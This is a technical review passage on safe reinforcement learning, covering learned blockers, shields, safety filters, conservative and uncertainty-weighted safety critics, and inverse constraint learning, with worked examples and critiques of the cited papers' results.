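The Atari blockers worked in the same games they were trained on. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a blocker would still work when the layout changed, using mazes of 5 × 5 cells, each with one goal and one lava cell. The agent had 50 steps, and it earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the lava. In one version it saw the whole map, and in a harder one it uncovered the map as it moved, seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around it.

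Kenton and colleagues trained deep Q-network agents on a fixed set of mazes until the agents stopped improving, then gave them a single attempt at each of a set of new mazes. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, but touching the lava did not. An ordinary agent trained on 1,000 mazes still walked into the lava in some of the new ones.

The blocker learned from the agent's deaths instead of human labels. During training, the researchers recorded every state and action and whether the agent died, and afterwards they trained a classifier on these records. In a new maze, the blocker first checked the action the agent rated highest. If the predicted risk was above a threshold, the blocker moved on to the agent's next choice. If it rejected every action, the attempt ended.

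The blocker reduced deaths in the new mazes, but with more than 100 training mazes, an agent with a blocker solved fewer new mazes than one without. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was too cautious and stopped some attempts that would have succeeded. This is plausible because each maze has only one lava cell, so at most one move from any position can be fatal. Whenever the blocker rejected every action, at most one of those rejections could be right.

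A cautious blocker can raise a weak agent's success rate but lower a strong agent's. Suppose the blocker turns 80% of deaths into successes but makes the agent fail in 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If the agent alone would die in 20% of the mazes and solve the rest, the blocker adds 16 percentage points to its success rate and takes away 4. If the agent alone would die in only 3%, the blocker adds 2.4 points and takes away nearly 5. More training mazes should improve the blocker as well as the agent, but the blocker has to improve fast enough to keep preventing more failures than it causes.

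Kenton and colleagues also reduced deaths by averaging the value estimates of nine independently trained networks, called an ensemble. In one maze, one network's estimates alone would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average favored a safe move. The researchers argue that in real applications avoiding deaths matters much more than solving most of the mazes. If so, the blocker may be worth using even though the agent solves fewer mazes with it.

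### Dangers set in motion earlier

The same researchers then ran tests in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, where an agent starting on the left must reach a coin on the right. In their simplified version, lava was the only obstacle. They trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined them by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Neither method significantly reduced deaths in new levels, although results improved slightly with 10 training levels.

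Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes from how long before death the agent makes its fatal mistake. In the small mazes, the agent dies one step after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot save itself in mid-air.

Saunders and colleagues had already drawn this distinction. They call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still prevent it just before it happens, and they used only catastrophes of this kind. The Pong paddle, for example, can turn back at the edge of the forbidden zone, so an overseer needs no skill at the game to keep it out. Losing a point is different because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer must understand the game well to prevent the loss.

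For a local danger, the backward reachable tube is hardly larger than the failure set, so a blocker only needs to recognize the last step before failure. The tube extends further back for other dangers, such as the lava corridor, where a classifier that blocks only the final step acts two cells too late.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a CoinRun agent could call for help before it died. To predict deaths, they combined the average of five agents' value estimates with the standard deviation of those estimates, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Including the standard deviation improved predictions of a death on the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predicting a death within the next 10 steps, and less for agents trained on more levels.

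Predicting that the agent will land in the lava is easier one step ahead, but less useful, because the agent is already falling and even a human who took over the controls could not save it. To allow a rescue, the warning would have to come before the jump.

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of timing with two versions of a task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck's top speed is 0.025 per step in both. In one version, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. A blocker modeled on that of Saunders and colleagues worked in the first version but failed in the second. It also failed in three tasks with a robot arm or a four-legged robot.

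Their own method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate, before each action, the next several steps under the agent's current policy. If the blocker finds a catastrophe anywhere in the simulation, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task. The human had to label only the forbidden area, because the simulation identified the states that led to it.

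With a perfect model and a long enough simulation, this method would flag every state in the tube. It would also flag some states outside the tube, because the agent's current policy may crash where a better one could still stop. Someone has to choose a simulation length that is long enough for the task, but increasing it further made little difference to the number of catastrophes or to performance. The length is therefore easier to choose than the fear radius.

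### What the agent does without its blocker

A blocker takes computing time and may not be available everywhere, so it would be convenient to remove it after training. That is safe only if the agent has learned the rule itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in a two-player version of Snake. Their shield calculated the risk of a collision from an exact model of the game, so errors in a learned boundary could not affect the result.

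They trained one agent without a shield and three with different shields. Two of the shields also penalized the agent by 100 points for each action they blocked. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1%, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
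| Shield that blocks risks above 1%, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents had earned more reward during training, but without a shield they did worse than the agent that had never had one. An agent whose shield blocks every dangerous move without a penalty never experiences a collision, so it can value a dangerous move as highly as any other. Adding a penalty helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty falls on moves that might lead to a collision later, which is harder to learn from than a penalty for the collision itself.

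An agent can also learn about danger from its blocker's mistakes. In one test, Xu and colleagues gave the agent no penalty for blocked actions. They expected an average score of about 50 in the puck task, because an agent that knows nothing about the forbidden area would cross it in about a quarter of runs. The agent scored higher because the blocker had sometimes failed during training, which let the agent enter the area and learn what happens there.

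Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. They trained an agent to move between points on a plane with a circular danger zone in the middle. The agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to its goal. In some versions, the researchers set this estimate's training target to zero for every action that would enter the zone. In others, they blocked such actions or did both. They then switched off all interventions and recorded 5,000 test runs for each version. In nearly all versions, the agent reached its goals accurately and stayed out of the core of the zone.

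Other learning methods gave mixed results under the same kinds of intervention, so blocking alone does not explain this success. Some reached their goals less accurately, and others avoided the zone only because they stayed far from their goals. The method of Zhang and colleagues also learns from failure, by lowering an agent's estimate for the actions it took if it ends up far from its original goal. The task was also easier than Snake because the danger zone was in the same place in training and testing, while the dangers in Snake depend on where both snakes are. The experiment shows that an agent can remember a fixed forbidden area, but it did not test whether the agent would avoid a new one.

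*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies the same problem in teams of robots that cross each other's paths. During training, a safety filter corrects any action that would bring a robot too close to an obstacle or another robot. When the researchers removed the filter, a team trained with a standard algorithm had a collision in 98.3% of runs.

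They give two reasons. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action. A robot that tries to drive straight at its neighbor ends up swerving, and the learning algorithm may credit the dangerous proposal with the safe result. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem. To deal with the first, the robots learned only from the actions they had actually carried out. To deal with the second, the researchers generated artificial near-collisions, asked the filter for the right action in each, and trained the robots to imitate it. They tested teams of three, as in training, and then teams of 16 in a setting with fewer obstacles:

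| Training | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm plus artificial near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| Both remedies | 0% | 7% |
| Imitating the filter only, with no reward | 0% | 2% |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions in familiar conditions but did not help the larger team. The artificial near-collisions helped in both settings, which suggests that the missing states were the bigger problem. Preventing collisions slightly reduced the share of goals reached. In the three-robot test, the teams that never collided reached 93% to 95% of their goals, compared with 100% for the standard algorithm.

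This remedy needs a filter that is correct even in situations nobody has recorded. Gadipudi and colleagues could calculate such a filter from the robots' positions and motion. A blocker trained on examples could be wrong in those situations, and the robots would then copy its mistakes.

Another approach is to add a safety term to the reward while the filter is active. *CBF-RL* (2025) does this and reports that a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the method to their own tasks, and it worked well for a single robot. Teams of three robots that had to brake gradually collided in 23% to 67% of runs. With four obstacles, they also reached at most about 12% of their goals. The safety term penalizes a robot for approaching anything, and every route through a crowded space comes close to something, so the robots learned to be too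 cautious to finish the task but still collided.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the agent learns to choose actions the filter will not need to correct. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way can eventually perform as well as any safe agent. The proof assumes a filter that prevents every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible. The Road Runner blocker did not prevent every violation, and the one in the lava mazes probably restricted the agent more than necessary.

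## Safety critics that overestimate danger

Some of the blockers in games and mazes missed dangers because their training data contained nothing similar. One remedy is to make the learned prohibition err on the side of caution, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did in 2020 with a conservative safety critic, which is designed to overestimate the probability of failure. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this critic is cautious in too many situations and propose one that is cautious mainly where its estimates are uncertain.

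### Why an ordinary critic underestimates danger

A safety critic learns largely from its own later estimates. After each step, training moves the estimate for the action just taken toward a target

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a')$$

where *c* is the cost of that step, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action the policy would take there. Information about a danger ten steps ahead reaches the current estimate through a chain of other estimates, and their errors come with it.

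*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why these errors do not cancel out. An agent trained to reduce costs prefers the action with the lowest estimate, which is often low by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Training then uses the lower estimate as the target for the previous step.

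Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two standard methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits each policy update so that the expected cost stays within the budget, and PID Lagrangian automatically adjusts how heavily costs count against the agent. The researchers compared the critics' estimates during training with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the critics consistently underestimated costs in several environments.

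If the critic underestimates danger, the prohibited region is too small, and the agent has a reason to seek out the dangerous states left outside it if the reward there is high. Experience eventually corrects the error, but only after the agent has done some of the harm.

### Training a critic to be pessimistic

Bharadhwaj and colleagues count only catastrophic failures as costs, so their critic estimates a probability of failure. It learns by minimizing

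$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

where *D* is the stored experience and π the current policy. The squared term is ordinary training, which moves each estimate toward its target. The bracket adds the pessimism. To make it small, the critic has to lower its estimates for the actions in the record and raise them for the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight α sets how strongly it does so.

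If the critic were a simple table, one could solve for each entry exactly:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here *D(a|s)* is the share of recorded visits to state *s* in which the agent took action *a*. Suppose a robot braked on 90% of its recorded visits to a state and accelerated on 10%, but its policy now brakes 40% of the time and accelerates 60%. With α at 0.05, the estimated probability of failure rises by 0.25 for accelerating and falls by about 0.03 for braking. Weighted by how often the robot now takes each action, the critic overestimates the danger by about 0.14. If the policy had not changed, the adjustment would be zero.

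The further the policy moves from the recorded behavior, the more the critic raises its estimate of danger, whether or not the new behavior is dangerous. This is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows what the new action leads to. But accelerating on an empty road gets the same increase as accelerating toward a wall, until the agent has accelerated on empty roads often enough to change the record.

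The agent uses the critic in two ways. During training, a weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, determines how much predicted danger counts against reward when the policy is updated. The critic also acts as a shield. The agent draws an action from its policy, and if the predicted risk is above a threshold, it draws again. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$$

where χ is the highest failure probability the designers will accept and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. More failures in one round therefore mean a stricter shield in the next.

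This threshold is very low in practice. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a γ of 0.99 and, in their main comparison, a χ of 0.03, so the threshold can never exceed 0.0003. If more than 3% of episodes in the previous round ended in failure, the threshold is negative, and no probability can fall below it. To keep the agent from searching forever, they limit it to 100 draws, after which it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk is above the threshold.

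When no action passes the shield, the shield only ranks the candidates by estimated danger. Overestimating danger then changes what the agent does only if it raises the estimates for some actions more than for others.

### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that the agent fails after a policy update. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \zeta + \chi - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta + \epsilon_C\,\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

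- **χ** is the accepted failure probability.
- **ζ** is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. It shrinks as the number of samples grows.
- **Δ** is the average amount by which the critic overstates the added danger of the new policy's actions. It has a minus sign because an agent that meets its limit according to an exaggerated estimate meets it with room to spare.
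- **δ** limits how far one update may change the policy. The agent collected its data under the old policy, so a larger change makes those data a poorer guide.
- **ε<sub>C</sub>** is the largest average change in failure probability, in any one state, from following the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's.

To bring the failure probability below χ, the pessimism has to outweigh the last term and the measurement error. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that a large enough α would achieve this in theory. The settings in their appendix make it possible to check how large the overestimate would have to be. They set δ to 0.01, and because they cap the critic's output at 1, they use 2 as the safe upper limit for ε<sub>C</sub>. The last term is then

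$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 2}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

Since the overestimate Δ is divided by 0.01, it would have to exceed 28 to cancel the last term of 2,800, but probabilities between 0 and 1 can't produce an overestimate larger than 2. With these settings, the bound is far above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. The true ε<sub>C</sub> may be far smaller than 2, but it would have to be under about 0.0007 for the last term alone to drop below 1. Smaller policy updates would also help, but with an overestimate of 1, δ would have to be about 800 times smaller than the paper's value to make the bound informative.

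The 100-draw limit creates a separate problem, because the proof assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the threshold. In practice, the agent takes the least risky candidate if none passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Without the limit, a very pessimistic critic would reject every action and the agent would never act.

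A further theorem shows that if the designers tighten χ over time in proportion to 1/√*t*, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to the square root of the amount of experience. Four times as much training therefore brings at most about twice as many failures. The proof drops the last two terms of the bound above by assuming that the pessimism outweighs the effect of policy changes, so it has the same weakness.

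The experiments also provide little evidence that the amount of pessimism matters in the way the theory suggests. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three.

### Five simulated robots

The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from its results in five simulated tasks:

| Task | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| A point-shaped agent crosses a maze with traps | It spends 25 time steps in traps |
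| A car with more complicated steering does the same | It runs out of health in the traps |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| A robot arm pushes a block across a table | The block's center leaves a marked rectangle |
| A four-legged robot walks as fast as it can | The robot falls |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their agent with a learner without safety constraints, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, CPO, and an agent whose safety critic used 20 networks to estimate uncertainty. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with rewards similar to or better than all the alternatives'. CPO and the agent with the 20-network critic also eventually came close to zero failures, so much of the advantage came from reaching that level sooner.

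The 20-network critic was designed to be cautious only where it lacked data, so its comparison with the conservative critic is relevant to the later dispute. The 20-network critic had more failures in these tasks, but that could be due to its particular uncertainty estimate rather than the general idea.

A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ at 0, the agents failed quite a few times at the start, and failures took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits. Some early failures are unavoidable if an agent learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed. To reduce them, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave agents in the car task 1,000 examples of states marked as safe or unsafe before training began. All the agents then failed less often, and the conservative critic benefited most.

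The conservative critic's rewards looked less favorable in an outside test by Mani and colleagues, who ran it for two million steps in two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation problems. It violated the safety constraints less than a competing method based on a different kind of constrained optimization, but it performed worse at the tasks.

### Pessimism in proportion to uncertainty

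Bethell and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to the shape of the conservative critic's estimates. Their policy improves by following the slope of the critic's output, which indicates how to change an action slightly to reduce the expected cost. If the critic rates almost everything as very dangerous, the slope is close to zero and the policy learns little about how to become safer. In regions that are already safe, false danger signals compete with the reward.

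Their Uncertain Safety Critic varies the pessimism from one recorded action to the next. It first measures how uncertain the critic is about an action, using

$$u(s,a) = g\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i^{\top} g_i + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g^{\top}$$

Here *g* measures how the prediction for this action would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, and the *g<sub>i</sub>* measure the same for the *B* examples in the current training batch. The small term δ*I* only ensures that the inverse exists. When many examples in the batch depend on the same weights in the same way, they constrain those weights and *u* is small, while *u* is large for an example that depends on weights the others hardly use.

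The simplest case is again a table with one weight per entry. There, the uncertainty *u* is almost exactly 1 divided by the number of times the entry appears in the batch. An action that appears once has an uncertainty of about 1, and one that appears four times has about 0.25. In a network, similar actions also add to each other's counts.

The weight on the pessimism is log(1 + *u*), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. In the table example, the action that appears once gets a weight of 0.69, or 1.39 if doubled, and the action that appears four times gets 0.22, or 0.45 if doubled. This weight multiplies a term that compares the predicted cost of the recorded action with those of alternatives in the same state. Bethell and colleagues draw the alternatives at random from all possible actions. Drawing them from a policy that already avoids danger would leave out most dangerous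 actions.

The loss formula in Bethell and colleagues' full paper and published abstract has a sign that contradicts this description. According to the text, the critic overestimates the cost of the alternatives, but minimizing the loss as printed would lower that predicted cost. The sign is probably a misprint, but if the program used it as printed, the critic in the experiments underestimated the cost of untried actions.

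Weighting the pessimism does not reduce the uncertainty. An action that the agent has rarely tried could keep its exaggerated cost indefinitely through Denrell's hot stove effect. Bethell and colleagues therefore add a second step, called refinement. After each update, they give each of the most uncertain examples in the batch a new target, which is the average cost of its nearest neighbors among the examples that the critic predicts with confidence, weighted by the inverse of their distance. If one neighbor at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 0.2, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the target is 0.05. A penalty on large changes limits how much a single refinement can change the critic.

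This refinement step assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar costs. Near the edge of a real hazard, that assumption can make the critic miss the danger. In the lava corridor, the log contains safe visits to cells 0 to 60 and a single fall at cell 90. The fall is the most isolated example, and its nearest neighbors are all safe, so refinement would pull its predicted cost toward zero. Ordinary training would push the prediction back up, since it still uses the real cost of the fall.

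Refinement also works only on examples the agent has recorded. It can smooth the estimates in regions with few examples, but it creates no targets for cells 61 to 89, which the agent has never visited.

### What the uncertain critic achieved

Bethell and colleagues tested the critics in six simulated tasks. In CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, a car drives to a goal past 9 or 20 hazards. In CarButton1 and CarButton2, it must press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons, with more hazards in the second version. The other two tasks involve a robot arm and a running robot with speed limits. All the critics guided the same underlying learning algorithm, so the experiments compare only the critics and do not test the complete method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

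For CarGoal2, they compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true one. Lower numbers are better:

| Error in the cost map | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the predicted cost | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and dangerous areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Spread of the predicted hazards | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The uncertain critic's slope error is 83% lower than the plain critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's, which supports the claim that its boundary follows the hazards more closely. However, the conservative critic was the best overall at distinguishing dangerous areas from safe ones. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to a uniform increase in predicted cost, but adding the same amount everywhere would not change the slope or the difference between two areas. The conservative critic must have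 raised the predicted cost much more in some areas than in others, as expected from its training objective.

A better map did not decide whether the agent could do this task. In CarGoal2, agents with all three critics reached the goal in every one of ten test runs after training, as did the agent with no safety mechanism. The critics differed in the button tasks, for which Bethell and colleagues give no map errors:

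| | CarButton1: training cost | CarButton1: test runs completed | CarButton1: test cost | CarButton2: training cost | CarButton2: test runs completed | CarButton2: test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.50 | 90% | 71.4 | 10.30 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Plain critic | 5.96 | 50% | 0 | 4.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 5.57 | 70% | 7.9 | 6.49 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain critic without refinement | 6.37 | 100% | 22.2 | 8.02 | 100% | 24.0 |
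| Uncertain critic | 6.02 | 100% | 15.9 | 6.32 | 100% | 13.6 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 40% in safety violations. In CarButton1, this is relative to the agent with no safety mechanism, as the published abstract states, and the exact reduction is 37%. The plain critic achieved the same reduction and the conservative critic achieved 41%, so the figure doesn't show an advantage over either. In CarGoal2, where the paper compares the uncertain critic with the plain one, the uncertain critic's cost was 11% lower (5.05 versus 5.65).

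The uncertain critic also exceeded the training cost budget of 5 in both button tasks and, slightly, in CarGoal2. With the running robot, its cost of 0.20 was twice the budget of 0.10. It stayed within budget in CarGoal1 and with the robot arm.

The uncertain agent's clearest advantage is in completing the button tasks. It never failed, while the conservative agent failed in three of ten test runs on CarButton1 and two of ten on CarButton2. With so few runs, this lead could partly be luck. If both agents were equally reliable and the runs independent, all five failures would fall to the conservative agent about 2% of the time. The uncertain agent's lead over the plain critic is much larger. CPO and the agent with no safety mechanism also completed nearly all their runs, but with much higher safety cost.

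In CarButton1, the uncertain agent's average test cost was twice the conservative agent's, but results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 28.4 and 15.9) that this difference could easily be chance. For each button pressed, the conservative agent incurred less cost than the uncertain agent in CarButton1 (about 11 versus 15.9) but more in CarButton2 (about 18 versus 13.6).

The CarGoal1 averages are based on even less evidence, since each comes from a single bad run. The uncertain agent had a mean test cost of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 2.10, and the conservative agent had a mean of 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.00. With ten runs, a standard deviation of exactly three times the mean is possible only if nine runs had zero cost. The remaining run had a cost of 7 for the uncertain agent and 20 for the conservative agent.

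Test costs also seem to be on a different scale from training costs. Each contact with a hazard is supposed to cost 0.2, but the average test costs in the driving tasks are all multiples of 0.1, as expected if each of the ten runs had a whole-number cost. If each contact cost 1 in testing, comparing test costs with the budget of 5 would be misleading.

The version without refinement also completed every button run, so the weighted pessimism alone was enough to complete them. Refinement reduced the average test cost by 28% in CarButton1 and 43% in CarButton2. The full method took about 20 hours to train in each of the three harder driving tasks, compared with 10 to 12 hours for the others.

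The conservative critic did not always make agents more cautious. With the running robot, its average test cost was 16.0, compared with 0.5 for the plain critic and 0.2 for the uncertain one. Overestimating costs evidently does not keep an agent safe if the agent cannot use the estimates to reduce those costs.

### Other ways to direct the caution

Gao and colleagues agree that overestimating costs is useful only in some places. In dangerous regions it keeps the agent away, but elsewhere it discourages useful exploration. They add an extra cost near states where the agent has recently incurred a real one. The similarity between the current state and a remembered one, measured in a compressed description of the state, is

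$$K = \frac{0.001}{\ell^2 + 0.001}$$

where ℓ is the distance between them. It is 1 at the remembered state itself, one half at a distance of about 0.03 and only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the extra caution stays close to known dangers. The algorithm also increases the extra cost while the critic's estimates are too low and reduces it when they are too high. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than with earlier methods and similar rewards.

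A safety critic that raises its danger estimates only near known hazards may fail to flag a new kind of hazard in unfamiliar states. Raising the estimates wherever the critic is uncertain can keep the agent away from the new hazard, but it will also keep the agent away from unfamiliar states that are safe.

Disagreement between several critics is another measure of uncertainty. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield with four cost critics. The training target uses the higher of two randomly chosen estimates, so one critic's mistake is less likely to make a dangerous action look safe. The critics' prediction error was largest in a running-robot task, where the shield was also more cautious. Ju and colleagues use a critic that predicts falls of a four-legged robot, and the spread of its estimates controls how strongly their shield corrects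 an action.

All these methods depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. Bethell and colleagues checked theirs and found that the critic's errors rose fairly steadily with its reported uncertainty. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which combines cautious cost estimates with a deliberate search for high rewards, names the reliability of its uncertainty estimates as its main limitation. If a critic reports low uncertainty in a region where its estimates are wrong, it adds little caution where caution is needed. The objective of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, by contrast, adds caution to any change in behavior, even when the critic's uncertainty is low. *COP-Q* (2026) cites two further methods that use pessimistic cost estimates, and criticizes earlier work for typically learning reward and safety separately or applying uncertainty only to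 costs.

### Penalties early in training

The plain critic's results in CarButton2 are hard to explain by pessimism in the critic. It was not trained to overestimate danger, yet its agent completed no test runs and incurred no cost. The agent's reward was close to zero, so it made almost no progress toward the button. The agent trained with PID Lagrangian behaved the same way in both button tasks. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other methods also often keep costs low by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task.

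Mani and colleagues describe a cause of overestimation that applies even without a pessimistic critic. Neural-network agents tend to give too much weight to their earliest experience, which is called primacy bias. An untrained agent fails often, so when failures carry heavy penalties, much of its early experience is punishment. It learns to overestimate the risk of everything, and the hot stove effect then keeps it from correcting the overestimate.

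They demonstrated the effect with a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. They trained the hand using CPO with different limits on the expected cost, where a lower limit acts much like a heavier penalty. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but became worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stopped moving. They used a limit of 0.1 for their other experiments with the hand because a limit of 0 also produced agents that learned nothing.

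The same overestimate gave their agent uniformly low values in the island grid. Those values resemble the flat cost map that Bethell and colleagues attribute to conservative critics, although the island agent had no safety critic.

A similar process may be why the plain critic's agent stopped succeeding in CarButton2 after about 1,000 episodes. Its weight on predicted costs starts at 1 and rises whenever an episode exceeds the budget, as early episodes probably did. But the weight falls again once costs are below the budget, so it cannot by itself explain why the agent never recovered. Bethell and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable slopes in the critic's estimates, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

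Mani and colleagues tried to correct primacy bias in a deep Q-network by occasionally resetting the network, so that the agent could learn afresh from a wider range of experience. The resets caused far more failures and did not significantly improve performance, because the agent also lost what it had correctly learned about danger.

Starting with a light penalty avoids the reset but permits more early failures. In experiments that included the conservative critic, Mani and colleagues found that a higher initial weight on safety reduced failures during training but also lowered final performance. A light start, like the gradually rising fear factor of Lipton and colleagues, is practical in simulation, where early failures damage no hardware. A physical robot may break before it benefits from the lighter penalty.

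## Constraints inferred from a driver's safe demonstrations

The danger models, blockers and safety critics described so far learned from failures or from a human who stepped in to prevent them. Inverse constraint learning uses demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong. The learner is given the expert's reward function and infers a prohibition where the expert passed up a more rewarding route. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The learner trains in a simulator without the lion, so if it only maximizes reward, it takes the lower bridge. A learner that also has demonstrations of an expert taking the longer route can infer that the lower bridge is prohibited, even without any information about the lion.

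### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the inference as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the most rewarding behavior that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then picks the constraint that penalizes this behavior most heavily compared with the expert's. In round *n*, the two steps are

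$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat c_n) \le \delta$$

$$\hat c_{n+1} = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\pi_i, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big]$$

where *J(π, f)* is the average total of *f* that policy π collects in a run, *r* is the reward, *π<sub>E</sub>* is the expert's policy and δ is a small tolerance. In practice, the constraint player is a classifier that learns to tell the states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

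Liu and colleagues work through the game on a grid. The learner first takes the direct path to the goal. The expert did not take it, so the constraint player forbids part of it. The learner then finds the next-best path, the constraint player forbids part of that one too, and they continue until the learner's path matches the expert's.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the resulting constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more. This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. The learned constraint may still differ from the true one in any state that the expert never visits.

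The learner could explain the expert's detour with a penalty instead of a prohibition, but the two generalize differently. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. An expert who always takes the second path could be obeying a ban on that state or responding to a penalty of 1.5 for entering it. If the second path's reward drops to 8, a learner that inferred the penalty switches to the first path, for a net reward of 8.5, but a learner that inferred the ban keeps to the second. A ban therefore carries over to new rewards better than a penalty does. Qadri and colleagues asked whether a ban also carries over to a new machine.

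### Why the learner recovers the tube

Their argument starts with two imaginary experts who maximize the same measure of performance. One must never enter the failure set, such as the trees in a forest, and the other must never enter its backward reachable tube. Lemma 4.1 shows that both experts have the same best policies:

- A policy that never enters the failure set cannot enter the tube either, because every path from there ends in failure.
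- A policy that never enters the tube cannot enter the failure set, because the failure set is part of the tube.

Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule an expert followed. In the lava corridor, a walker who avoids the lava and one who avoids reaching cell 88 at full speed both brake by cell 87.

The first step of the proof assumes worst-case wind and other disturbances, as does the definition of the tube. In milder conditions, an expert could enter the tube and still stay safe, and the demonstrations would then include states from which, according to the theory, failure is unavoidable.

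The lemma does not determine which of the two sets a learner will infer. Theorem 4.2 settles this for an ideal learner that plays a single round of the game. Both the expert and the learner get a bonus for varied behavior, so each of them sometimes visits every state open to it. The learner starts with no constraint and visits every state. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best possible classifier then gives each state the score

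$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. If the expert passes through some safe state on one trip in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 recorded trips includes it. The classifier then has the same evidence about that state as about a state inside the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but point out that demonstrations of many tasks come closer because together they reach more of the state space.

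### One obstacle and two simulated cars

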